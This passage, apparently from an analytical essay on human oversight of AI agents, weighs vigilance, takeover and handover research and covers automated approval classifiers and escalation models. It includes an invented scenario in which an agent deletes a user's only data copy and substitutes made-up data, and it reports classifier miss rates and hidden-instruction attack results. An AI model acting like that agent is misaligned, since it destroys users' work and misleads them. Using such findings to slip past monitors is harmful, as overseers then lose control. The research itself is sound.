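with all the times measured from the first visible sign of trouble. To see what this means for the survey data, suppose that the researcher takes 20 seconds to notice a suspicious line, 45 seconds to open the folder and realise that it holds her only copy, and 5 seconds to stop the agent. These times are invented, but they are reasonable for someone who is reading the feed and knows the project. She needs 70 seconds in all.

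If the feed shows the deletion only after it has happened, she has no time to save the folder, however closely she is watching. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly describes an agent asking for permission after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control". She may still prevent later damage. Suppose that at call 170, four minutes after the deletion, the agent finds that a script can't load the survey data and substitutes made-up sample data. She has 240 seconds to prevent that, which is plenty.

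Now suppose a warning sign appears ten calls before the deletion. At call 140, the agent writes that it will soon clear out some old exports and names the survey folder. At 12 seconds a call, the deletion is 120 seconds away. The table shows how the outcome depends on what she is doing and how fast the agent works.

| Situation | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Time until deletion | In time? |
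|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion appears only afterwards | 20 s | 45 s | 5 s | 70 s | 0 s | No |
| Warning at call 140, and she is reading the feed | 20 s | 45 s | 5 s | 70 s | 120 s | Yes |
| Same warning, but she is answering an email | 90 s | 45 s | 5 s | 140 s | 120 s | No |
| Same email, but she pauses the agent before investigating | 90 s | 5 s | 5 s | 100 s | 120 s | Yes |
| Warning at call 140, pausing first, with one call a second | 20 s | 5 s | 5 s | 30 s | 10 s | No |

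Pausing the agent first helps because the researcher needs only enough understanding to be suspicious. She can work out the rest while the agent is stopped, and if the alarm was false, she has lost a minute. Passi and Singh (2026) object in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is little help to people who don't know what the agent has been doing or when to stop it. They are right that she needs some knowledge to tell when to pause. A message about old exports, for example, will worry her only if she remembers that her survey data arrived as an export. But she can find out what else the agent has done after she pauses it.

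She may also get no warning. *CURA* (2026) tests automatic alarms for agents that operate computers. The length of a run alone separated failed runs from successful ones almost as well as length combined with other signals from the run. An unusually long run is therefore a reason to look more closely, but length would not reveal one bad deletion in a run that was otherwise going well.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that preventing bad actions is easier than catching them. In the study, 48 people oversaw agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in successful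 interventions. Going by what participants said, intervening depended on recognising when a risky moment needed their judgment, as well as on having the right controls. This fits the condition above, because a good plan can remove the dangerous step, whereas a better stop button shortens only the last and shortest of the three times.

Once the agent has stopped, understanding the run can take much longer than 45 seconds. Passi and Singh describe a team of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the researcher has a copy of the project from before the run, she might do better to discard the agent's work and start again with clearer instructions. That would take a few minutes of typing and 40 minutes of waiting,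 and it would not restore anything missing from the copy.

### Whether people who watch more understand more

The most relevant evidence comes from *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), a study of ten experienced developers. In March 2026, the developers spent up to two and a quarter hours using the coding agent GitHub Copilot to add features to an application that none of them had seen before. The application tracks golf rounds and competitions and has about 67,000 lines of code. After each task, the developers explained their approach and how their solution worked. Three language models graded each explanation, and the majority grade counted. The models checked explanations of the solution against the code that the developer had produced.

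The experimenters also worked out from screen recordings how much of the session each developer spent monitoring the agent while it read files, edited code and ran commands. The five developers with the higher understanding scores monitored it for about 27% of the session, compared with 11% for the other five.

Monitoring was much less closely related to whether the code worked than to understanding. When Qiao and colleagues divided the same ten people by how many automatic tests they had passed, the gap in monitoring time was 5.5 points. Most of that gap came from one developer who monitored for almost 40% of the session. Without that person, the gap by performance would fall to 1.1 points, while the gap by understanding would still be about 13.

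Two developers account for the difference between the groupings. The first passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, after monitoring for about 12% of the session. This developer told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The second passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding, after monitoring for 38% of the session. If the agent had failed at the end, the second developer would probably have been better able to take over, although someone choosing by test results alone would have picked the first.

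Qiao and colleagues do not claim that watching causes understanding, and their study could not show that it does. The developers chose how much to watch, and those who could already follow what the agent was doing had more reason to keep watching, so understanding may have led to watching. Careful people may also watch more and explain better. Finally, monitoring was measured as a share of the session, so developers who spent more of the session writing prompts had less of it left for watching.

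The measurements add further doubt. A screen recording can't show whether anyone was reading an open window. The understanding scores come from only the first two tasks, while the monitoring figures cover all of them. The groups' scores were also closer than the labels "high" and "low" suggest. Without the two unusual cases, the four high scorers averaged 10.8 points and the four low scorers 8.5. An experiment could randomly assign people to watch the feed or do something else, then have everyone repair the same fault. It would also measure takeover itself, since explaining working code is a different task from fixing a broken run.

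Tang and colleagues compared watching with doing in an experiment on manipulative websites. Each of their 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent on eight others. The agent's runs were recordings, which participants could pause or skip. Participants avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often.

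When overseeing the agent, people often avoided manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, rather than by understanding the websites better. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they did the task themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and 13 said they had to guess the reasons for its choices. Only about 11 people faced each manipulation in each condition, so the comparisons are rough. But they suggest that a person who watches an agent may know enough to stop it, yet understand the situation less well than if she had done the task herself.

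People who already know the code may get more from watching. For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers using an agent on 33 real problems in projects they had contributed to. The developers followed the agent live after 84% of their prompts. They usually learned enough from this about how it had gathered information, since they reviewed that part after only 7% of its responses. One developer saw that a set of tests was taking a long time, knew from experience that the tests must be failing, and began working on the problem by hand before the agent had discovered the failure.

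That takeover succeeded, and it depended on knowledge that the feed did not contain. The 84% is probably far above what people do in private, because these developers were thinking aloud in front of an observer and most had never used such an agent before. They stopped the agent early after only 11% of prompts and went back to an earlier point in only 15% of the problems, preferring to send another prompt and correct the work as it stood. One of them warned that this could mean continuing with a wrong approach.

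### Checks that miss the fault

After stopping the agent, the researcher has to test her ideas about what went wrong. The 36 people in Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment were in a similar position, reviewing code after the agent had finished. Some of the code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they did at least one check beyond the required one. But many of these checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have exposed the defect. In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have looked relevant but revealed nothing. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero.

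Forty-three of the defects survived. In 34 cases, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five, the participant produced the evidence but did not see what it meant, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. So the main difficulty was knowing what to test. A person who had worked out the refund rule for herself might have thought of the right test, but the experiment did not include such a group.

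People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated their checking of the fixed one almost a point higher on average, on a five-point scale. After a takeover, the researcher would therefore learn less from asking herself whether she feels sure than whether she checked more carefully than usual.

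Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less.

### Coming back to a run

Most people who take over from an agent will have missed part of the run. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 people each ran three tasks at once, and eight said they would want to leave the agent working and come back to review. Summaries and screenshots helped participants see what had happened while they were away, but nine complained that the material was wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. One said that if they missed the point when it came up, it was hard to go back.

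In two further studies, participants imagined returning to a finished run and had to judge whether its answer was correct. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The researcher could easily make this mistake. Running the tests, deleting leftovers, updating the scripts and running the tests again is a sensible way to tidy a project, and a summary that listed only those steps would give her no reason to ask about one folder.

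The last study compared the original record of the run with a redesigned one that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence for each. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the old. But they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new version and 35 of 48 with the old, which is no meaningful improvement. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were also more confident with the new version, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, but it is a reason to be careful with the takeover condition, because a display can shorten the time people take to understand a run, or to believe they understand it, without making them right more often.

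Four people in the first study wanted to return to the step with the error, change that step and let the agent continue from there. For the researcher, that would mean going back to call 149 and telling the agent to leave the survey folder alone. She would not have to redo the earlier work, but this would not bring back the folder.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's actions by the user's goals instead of chronologically. Someone returning to the tidying job could then review just the calls the agent made to clear out files, perhaps ten instead of 200, though she would still have to recognise the one that was wrong.

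### Watching for signs that matter to the work

Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do its routine analyses acceptably. One task was to decide, from video of a walking fly, when each leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. To check such an analysis quickly, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, an earlier step has gone wrong.

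A check like this takes seconds and doesn't require reading the agent's messages. It works because he knows what flies do. Passi and Singh argue that live displays should show a few such signs, chosen for the task, because a scrolling log of everything the agent does is too much to interpret while the agent is still acting.

The same task also shows the limits of such signs. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent passes data from one kind to the other without adjusting for this, every label moves by one frame of video. The code runs without errors and the lines on the plot still alternate, even though the labels are wrong. Someone who has made this mistake before might think to look for it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a given failure rated it as more noticeable than people who merely considered it plausible. One reason may be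 that people can remember only the failures they noticed.

In another task, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of a single fly instead, and by luck the result was close enough to pass. The team discovered this only by reviewing the agent's steps afterwards. Anyone who took over the analysis and trusted it because the answer passed could have used the same faulty method on the next set of flies.

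Passi and Singh present the leg-movement task as a lesson about live monitoring, but the laboratory team ran its agents under fixed conditions and examined the results and records later, rather than watching continuously. The fieldwork therefore shows what a knowledgeable person would look for, and does not measure how often anyone catches such errors during a run. Passi and Singh consider live monitoring exceptionally difficult, since the watcher has to do everything a later reviewer does while the agent keeps changing the situation.

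They also see a need for steering, which means setting the agent's limits and instructions before it starts, but they warn that this is demanding too. The laboratory team argued about how much to specify. A sparse prompt left the agent to fill in more of the method, and it could misread the task, but by the time the scientists had written a very detailed prompt, they had already done much of the thinking. Part of this dilemma arose because they were testing agents and did not want to give away the answers. An ordinary user has no reason to hold back a useful warning, although she cannot anticipate every mistake.

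Steering can also make a later takeover easier. A researcher who has gone through the plan with her agent knows the goal, the constraints and the intended order of work before anything goes wrong. If she has also denied the agent permission to change the data folder, she does not have to stop it at call 150 before it changes the data.

### How far aircraft and cars are a guide

An agent usually waits when someone pauses it, and this is its most important difference from a moving car. Drivers have to act within seconds because the car keeps moving, so their takeover times don't give a useful deadline for a programmer, who can pause the run and spend an afternoon studying it. A programmer does face time pressure when the agent is changing a live system that other people depend on. Drivers and programmers can both respond, by braking or by pressing Escape, well before they understand the situation.

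Agents also leave a record, so the four engineers who could not say how many functions their finished script contained could have found out in a few seconds. Experiments that test what people remember about a system probably exaggerate how badly a watcher would cope when she can look things up. This objection applies less to Endsley and Kiris's finding, because full automation impaired people's understanding of what the facts meant, which a log doesn't supply.

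Because users can reverse many of an agent's actions, they can often reasonably check less than a pilot should. The research on complacency still describes how people behave when a system is reliable, but their lapses do less harm when a mistake takes two minutes to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends making more actions reversible by having agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin. The older warnings about complacency still apply fully to actions that nobody can reverse. Even when actions are reversible, a user who doesn't know which step was wrong may discard good work along with the bad.

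In other respects, watching an agent is harder. A driver can recognize an obstacle in the road by looking at it, but a wrong deletion looks the same as a correct one. People therefore probably detect errors of meaning less often than they detected the signals in experiments with clocks, lights and road hazards. The finding from driving that seems most likely to apply to agents is that people can see a problem and still expect the automation to deal with it. Agents may encourage this expectation because they often give a plausible reason for what they are about to do. An agent that has misunderstood its task also usually continues without warning, whereas an autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects.

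Response speed matters most when a single action can do permanent damage. About three seconds was too little time for some drivers on the Volvo test track, and a command can delete a folder in a fraction of a second. People have no reason to respond faster at a computer than in a car, so the research on response times shows that watching can't protect against a fast, irreversible action that comes without warning.

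The last difference is that people who watch agents may never have learned to do the work themselves. Pilots learn to fly before they supervise an autopilot, and most drivers have driven by hand. Research on how automation erodes skill assumes that people had the skill to begin with. But many people who use coding agents have never read the code in question, and some cannot program at all. Kessel and Wickens found that people who had controlled a system were better at monitoring it afterwards, while practice at monitoring alone did not make people better at it. Similarly, in the hidden-defect experiment, programming skill helped people but familiarity with agents did not. A year of supervising agents may therefore do little to prepare a non-programmer to take over from one.

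A person who could not have done the agent's work can still stop the agent and ask it, or a second agent, to explain what happened and repair it. Pilots of a failing aircraft have no such option. But Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and a person who could not have done the work has little to check that account against.

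## Measures that keep watchers attentive and ready

The researcher could have failed to protect her survey data at several steps, and no single remedy would have helped at all of them. A rest break might have made her more likely to notice the deletion, but it would not have helped her know what the folder held. A good summary of the run would have helped her repair the damage, but only once she knew about it. Most tests of such remedies come from laboratories, airports and flight simulators, and few involve agents.

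### Rest breaks and rotation

Breaks help watchers recover from fatigue and relieve boredom. Mackworth's observers did better after half an hour off. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport staff who X-ray cabin baggage to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen. Many spend those ten minutes at another post, such as searching bags by hand.

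Tests with professional screeners give this rule little support. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an experiment where one group looked at images for a full hour and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks did not affect how well people detected prohibited items, although working without them may have caused more distress. In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and their hit rate fell during a session only when they judged many images per minute. Session lengths varied, so some of the decline may have been missed because tiring screeners stopped early. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

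A break does not always restore attention either. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people watched for 30 minutes, took a break and watched for ten more. Their sensitivity after the break was still lower than in their first ten minutes.

A break causes little disruption, because the agent can usually wait. Rotation is more disruptive, because a colleague who takes over the watching at minute 20 arrives fresh but doesn't know that the survey data came as an export. Nobody appears to have tested either measure on people watching agents. Typical sessions already contain frequent pauses, so breaks would matter mainly in long runs.

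### Feedback and cues

Mackworth's observers improved when they heard how well they were doing, and the people who reviewed agents' code fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results. But when errors are rare, feedback can make people miss more of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which about half of the images contained a target with one in which far fewer did. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell images with targets from those without. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the average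 may be too high.

This is probably because most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. A researcher who heard "correct" after each of 149 harmless calls would learn mainly that she could stop looking. Feedback about misses has the opposite effect. Some experimenters falsely told people that they had missed targets, which made them more willing to report one. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, such exaggerated feedback made people too willing to report a tumour. An employer probably couldn't keep deceiving its staff this way for long.

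A cue warns that a signal may be about to appear, so the watcher can concentrate when cued and relax between cues. In 2003, Hitchcock and colleagues tested cues with a 40-minute air traffic control task. People whose cues were always right kept up their performance to the end. Performance declined in the other groups. By the end, people with less reliable cues performed worse, and those without cues performed worst.

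An agent feed could cue watchers by flagging deletions, payments or messages to outsiders. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitors that halt an agent or call in a person, especially when an action is serious or irreversible. It also warns that poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm users.

How useful a flag is depends heavily on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 83% of bad calls and 1 in 250 good calls, which are roughly the figures Anthropic has published for its automated check. If 1 call in 200 is bad, about half of the flags would be genuine. If the monitor flagged 5% of good calls instead, only about 1 flag in 13 would be genuine. Flags also make it easier to miss the errors they don't cover, because people may take the absence of a flag as a sign that a call is safe.

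### Planted signals

Airports also make rare signals more frequent through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports do this to about 1–4% of images, and the screener finds out straight away whether she caught the planted threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88% of these threats. At many airports, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

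Planted signals raise the prevalence of signals, and a sensible watcher responds by relaxing her criterion. With one bad call among 200, the ideal watcher described earlier (d' of 2.93, misses and false alarms equally bad) has a criterion of 1.81 and catches 36% of bad calls. If the software adds ten planted errors, 11 of the 210 calls are worth reporting. The ratio of good calls to bad ones falls from 199 to about 18, so her best criterion becomes

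c = ln(18.1) / 2.93 = 0.99

She then catches 68% of bad calls, whether planted or real, and her false alarms rise from 0.1 to 1.4 per run. Her d' is the same, but she now acts on weaker evidence.

Experiments have found that scattering extra targets among the ordinary displays in a search task modestly improves detection of the ordinary targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a T or an O among similar shapes. With the extra targets, the share of ordinary targets people found rose from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment, and from 68.0% to 75.6% in another that tracked eye movements.

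The eye tracker showed that planting targets also changed where people looked. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the experimenters planted most often, and they less often missed a target because they had never looked at it. This benefit is different from a relaxed criterion, and false alarms did not increase, though they were too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d'. Planting helped even without feedback, so the apparent frequency of targets seems to be the main cause. Feedback still improved performance overall.

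The benefit did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of target. Planting only Ts did not make people better at finding Os, or vice versa. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier found that putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a rare gun.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets in the images with having two people check every image. Planting let one observer do the first check with about the same workload, and raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In these experiments, which used blurred discs in place of tumours, planting increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Only 14 people did the initial checking in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The observers knew about the planted targets, as professional staff usually would.

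Short bursts of frequent targets can also help people notice rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked. It also raised false alarms, and Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

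Planted images have to look real, or a screener could learn to spot their flaws instead of weapons. Screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that 34% of a sample of these images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying where no terrorist would hide it.

An employer could plant errors in an agent feed by changing only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers. That study only measured attention, and nobody appears to have tested whether planting errors would improve it. Agents make many kinds of errors, which is a serious obstacle. Planted deletions might make the researcher better at noticing deletions, but probably not at noticing a wrong date or a skipped page. Each planted deletion also interrupts her, and she might dismiss a real one as another test.

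Planted errors are also a slow way to assess one person. Buser found that a screener needs to see around 100 planted images before her hit rate is a minimally reliable measure of her performance. At one planted error per working day, reaching 100 would take nearly five months.

### Keeping people ready to take over

Noticing more errors does not prepare people to fix them, but handing the work back to them for a while might help with both. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one used to study complacency. Over three half-hour sessions, an automatic routine handled the engine task while people did the other tasks. In the middle of the second session, some people took over the engine task for ten minutes before returning it to the routine.

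All groups caught few of the routine's failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After doing the task by hand, people caught significantly more than those whose automation had continued throughout. Manual control also helped when the experimenters gave it only to people who had been monitoring badly. But the study measured how well people noticed failures, so it doesn't show that they became better at recovering from them.

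In the 40-minute run, the same proportion of manual work would be four to five minutes. The researcher could clear out a few of the old folders herself, which would make her look inside them and decide what counts as a leftover. This slows the job and only works for people who know how to do it. No experiment seems to have tried it with agents.

Intermediate levels of automation keep a person involved throughout. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation study, people at these levels recovered faster than those who had used full automation. In 2004, Kaber and Endsley used a control task that alternated between automated and manual periods. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness, but this was not associated with better performance or lower workload.

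Approval prompts are technically an intermediate level of automation, but someone who approves by reflex gets little of the benefit. Involving people at the planning stage may work better, because plan-based oversight was associated with fewer problematic actions in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Another way to keep people thinking is to ask for their answer before showing them the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some had to ask to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most.

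The equivalent for an agent would be to ask a question before deleting a folder, such as "What do you expect this folder to contain?" The researcher would have to remember the survey data or open the folder to answer. If the agent asked a similar question before every tool call, the researcher would soon click through without thinking. The experiment tested single decisions with an AI adviser, so it is only indirect evidence about a long agent run.

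Handover summaries help with a later problem, when the person taking over doesn't know what has happened. Hospitals have tested them thoroughly. In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that taught junior doctors to explain, in a fixed order, how ill the patient is, what has happened, what remains to be done and what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and handovers took no longer. The programme also included training and observation, and the study had no separate control group, so the summaries may not account for the whole reduction.

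The nearest equivalent for agents is the redesigned run record that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. It made people faster but hardly more accurate, and unlike the hospital method, it did not require them to restate the situation. A summary written by the agent can also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent mistook the survey folder for leftovers, its summary will probably describe the folder as leftovers. A list of deleted files taken directly from the computer would avoid this problem.

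### Proposals for overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues include many of these measures in an inventory of proposals for companies that build agents and organisations that use them. They did not test any of the proposals on people overseeing agents. The table lists the six groups of measures with the closest evidence for each.

| Group | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first, answering questions before a risky action | Less overreliance in an experiment with an AI adviser |
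| Decision design | Limits on the agent, review in batches, automated checks | Plan-based oversight of web agents, published tests of automated checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreement, planting errors | Planted targets in visual search |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, learning to recognise one's own inattention | Better monitoring after manual control |
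| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Mixed results for breaks |
| Role design | Qualified reviewers, no targets for volume of output | Models of incentives |

Mitchell and colleagues propose two monitoring ideas of their own. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks her review times can leave the window open longer.

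They recommend using several measures together, and point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors work even if a tired person doesn't realise she is tired. This is a good reason to prefer them to training in self-awareness, especially since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias. But the measures can also conflict. Rotation removes the person who knows the run best, and extra questions add to the workload that breaks are meant to relieve.

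### How many actions to escalate

Every question and prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates what happens when an agent escalates more of its actions to a reviewer who tires. The simulation uses 125 deliberately difficult actions, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run automatically.

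The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of earlier reviews, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, and reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

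With few escalations, many dangerous actions run without review. Escalating more actions makes the system safer at first. Beyond a certain point, it makes the system less safe, because the additional cases are mostly harmless and tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
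|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the simulation shows what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that the curve starts far too high. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, however long the gap between prompts.

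The benefit of escalating fewer actions also depends on how well the risk scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones. If the scores were no better than chance, escalating everything would be safest even in this model, because an exhausted reviewer still catches one in five dangerous actions, while an unreviewed action is never caught.

In the invented run, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who had to approve all 200 calls would have a 20% chance of catching the deletion at call 150. Under the model, she would be certain to catch it if she had to review only the ten deletions. No real reviewer is that reliable, but the comparison shows how much it could help to choose well which calls need approval. The safest shares in the table can't be applied to ordinary work, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous.

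### Letting software approve routine actions

Claude Code has gone further and stopped asking people about most actions. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made Auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default. In October the company announced that most other Claude apps would make the same change on those plans. Organisations on Enterprise plans initially had to opt in.

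In this mode, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without approval. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrower rule allows, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. A fast first stage allows or flags each action, and a slower second stage reviews the flagged ones. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

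In Anthropic's published results, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In signal detection terms, d', which measures how well the system separates dangerous actions from harmless ones, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. The criterion, which reflects how much evidence it takes to trigger a block, rises from about −0.1 to 0.85.

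| Test of the classifier | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of agents overstepping instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before improvements | 12% |
| The same kind of attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for the survey data, because it comes from real mistakes by agents that were trying to help. It is also the least certain, since nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. The researcher asked the agent to clear out leftover files, so the deletion in her case could be an error of this kind.

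OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested both products with hidden instructions designed to make an agent harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded, so the check seems to have prevented about 70% of the successful attacks. The two products' checks are harder to compare because Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without Auto mode, so most of the difference comes from the models. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

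These checks change what people still have to do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose the ability to engage with a system that rarely requires their input. A user who has seen no prompts for weeks might face a hard case with little idea of what the agent has been doing. In the flight-simulator research, people monitored less well as automation became more reliable, which supports part of this concern.

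But answering prompts by reflex is poor practice for judging hard cases. If an automated check sends a person only suspicious actions, a larger share of the actions she sees will be dangerous, and people catch more bad commands when bad commands are common. She also has less opportunity to form a habit of approving. Careful reviewers have the most to lose from automated approval, because they would otherwise have been practising their judgment. No study appears to have compared how well people handle a difficult case after months with and without automated approval.

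Reducing the number of prompts also doesn't prevent the errors that a check lets through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users can also add rules for actions that the classifier must never approve. A backup and a rule against deleting anything in the survey folder would protect the data better than asking the researcher to concentrate for 40 minutes.

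Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, however good automated checks become. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. It was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone this to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
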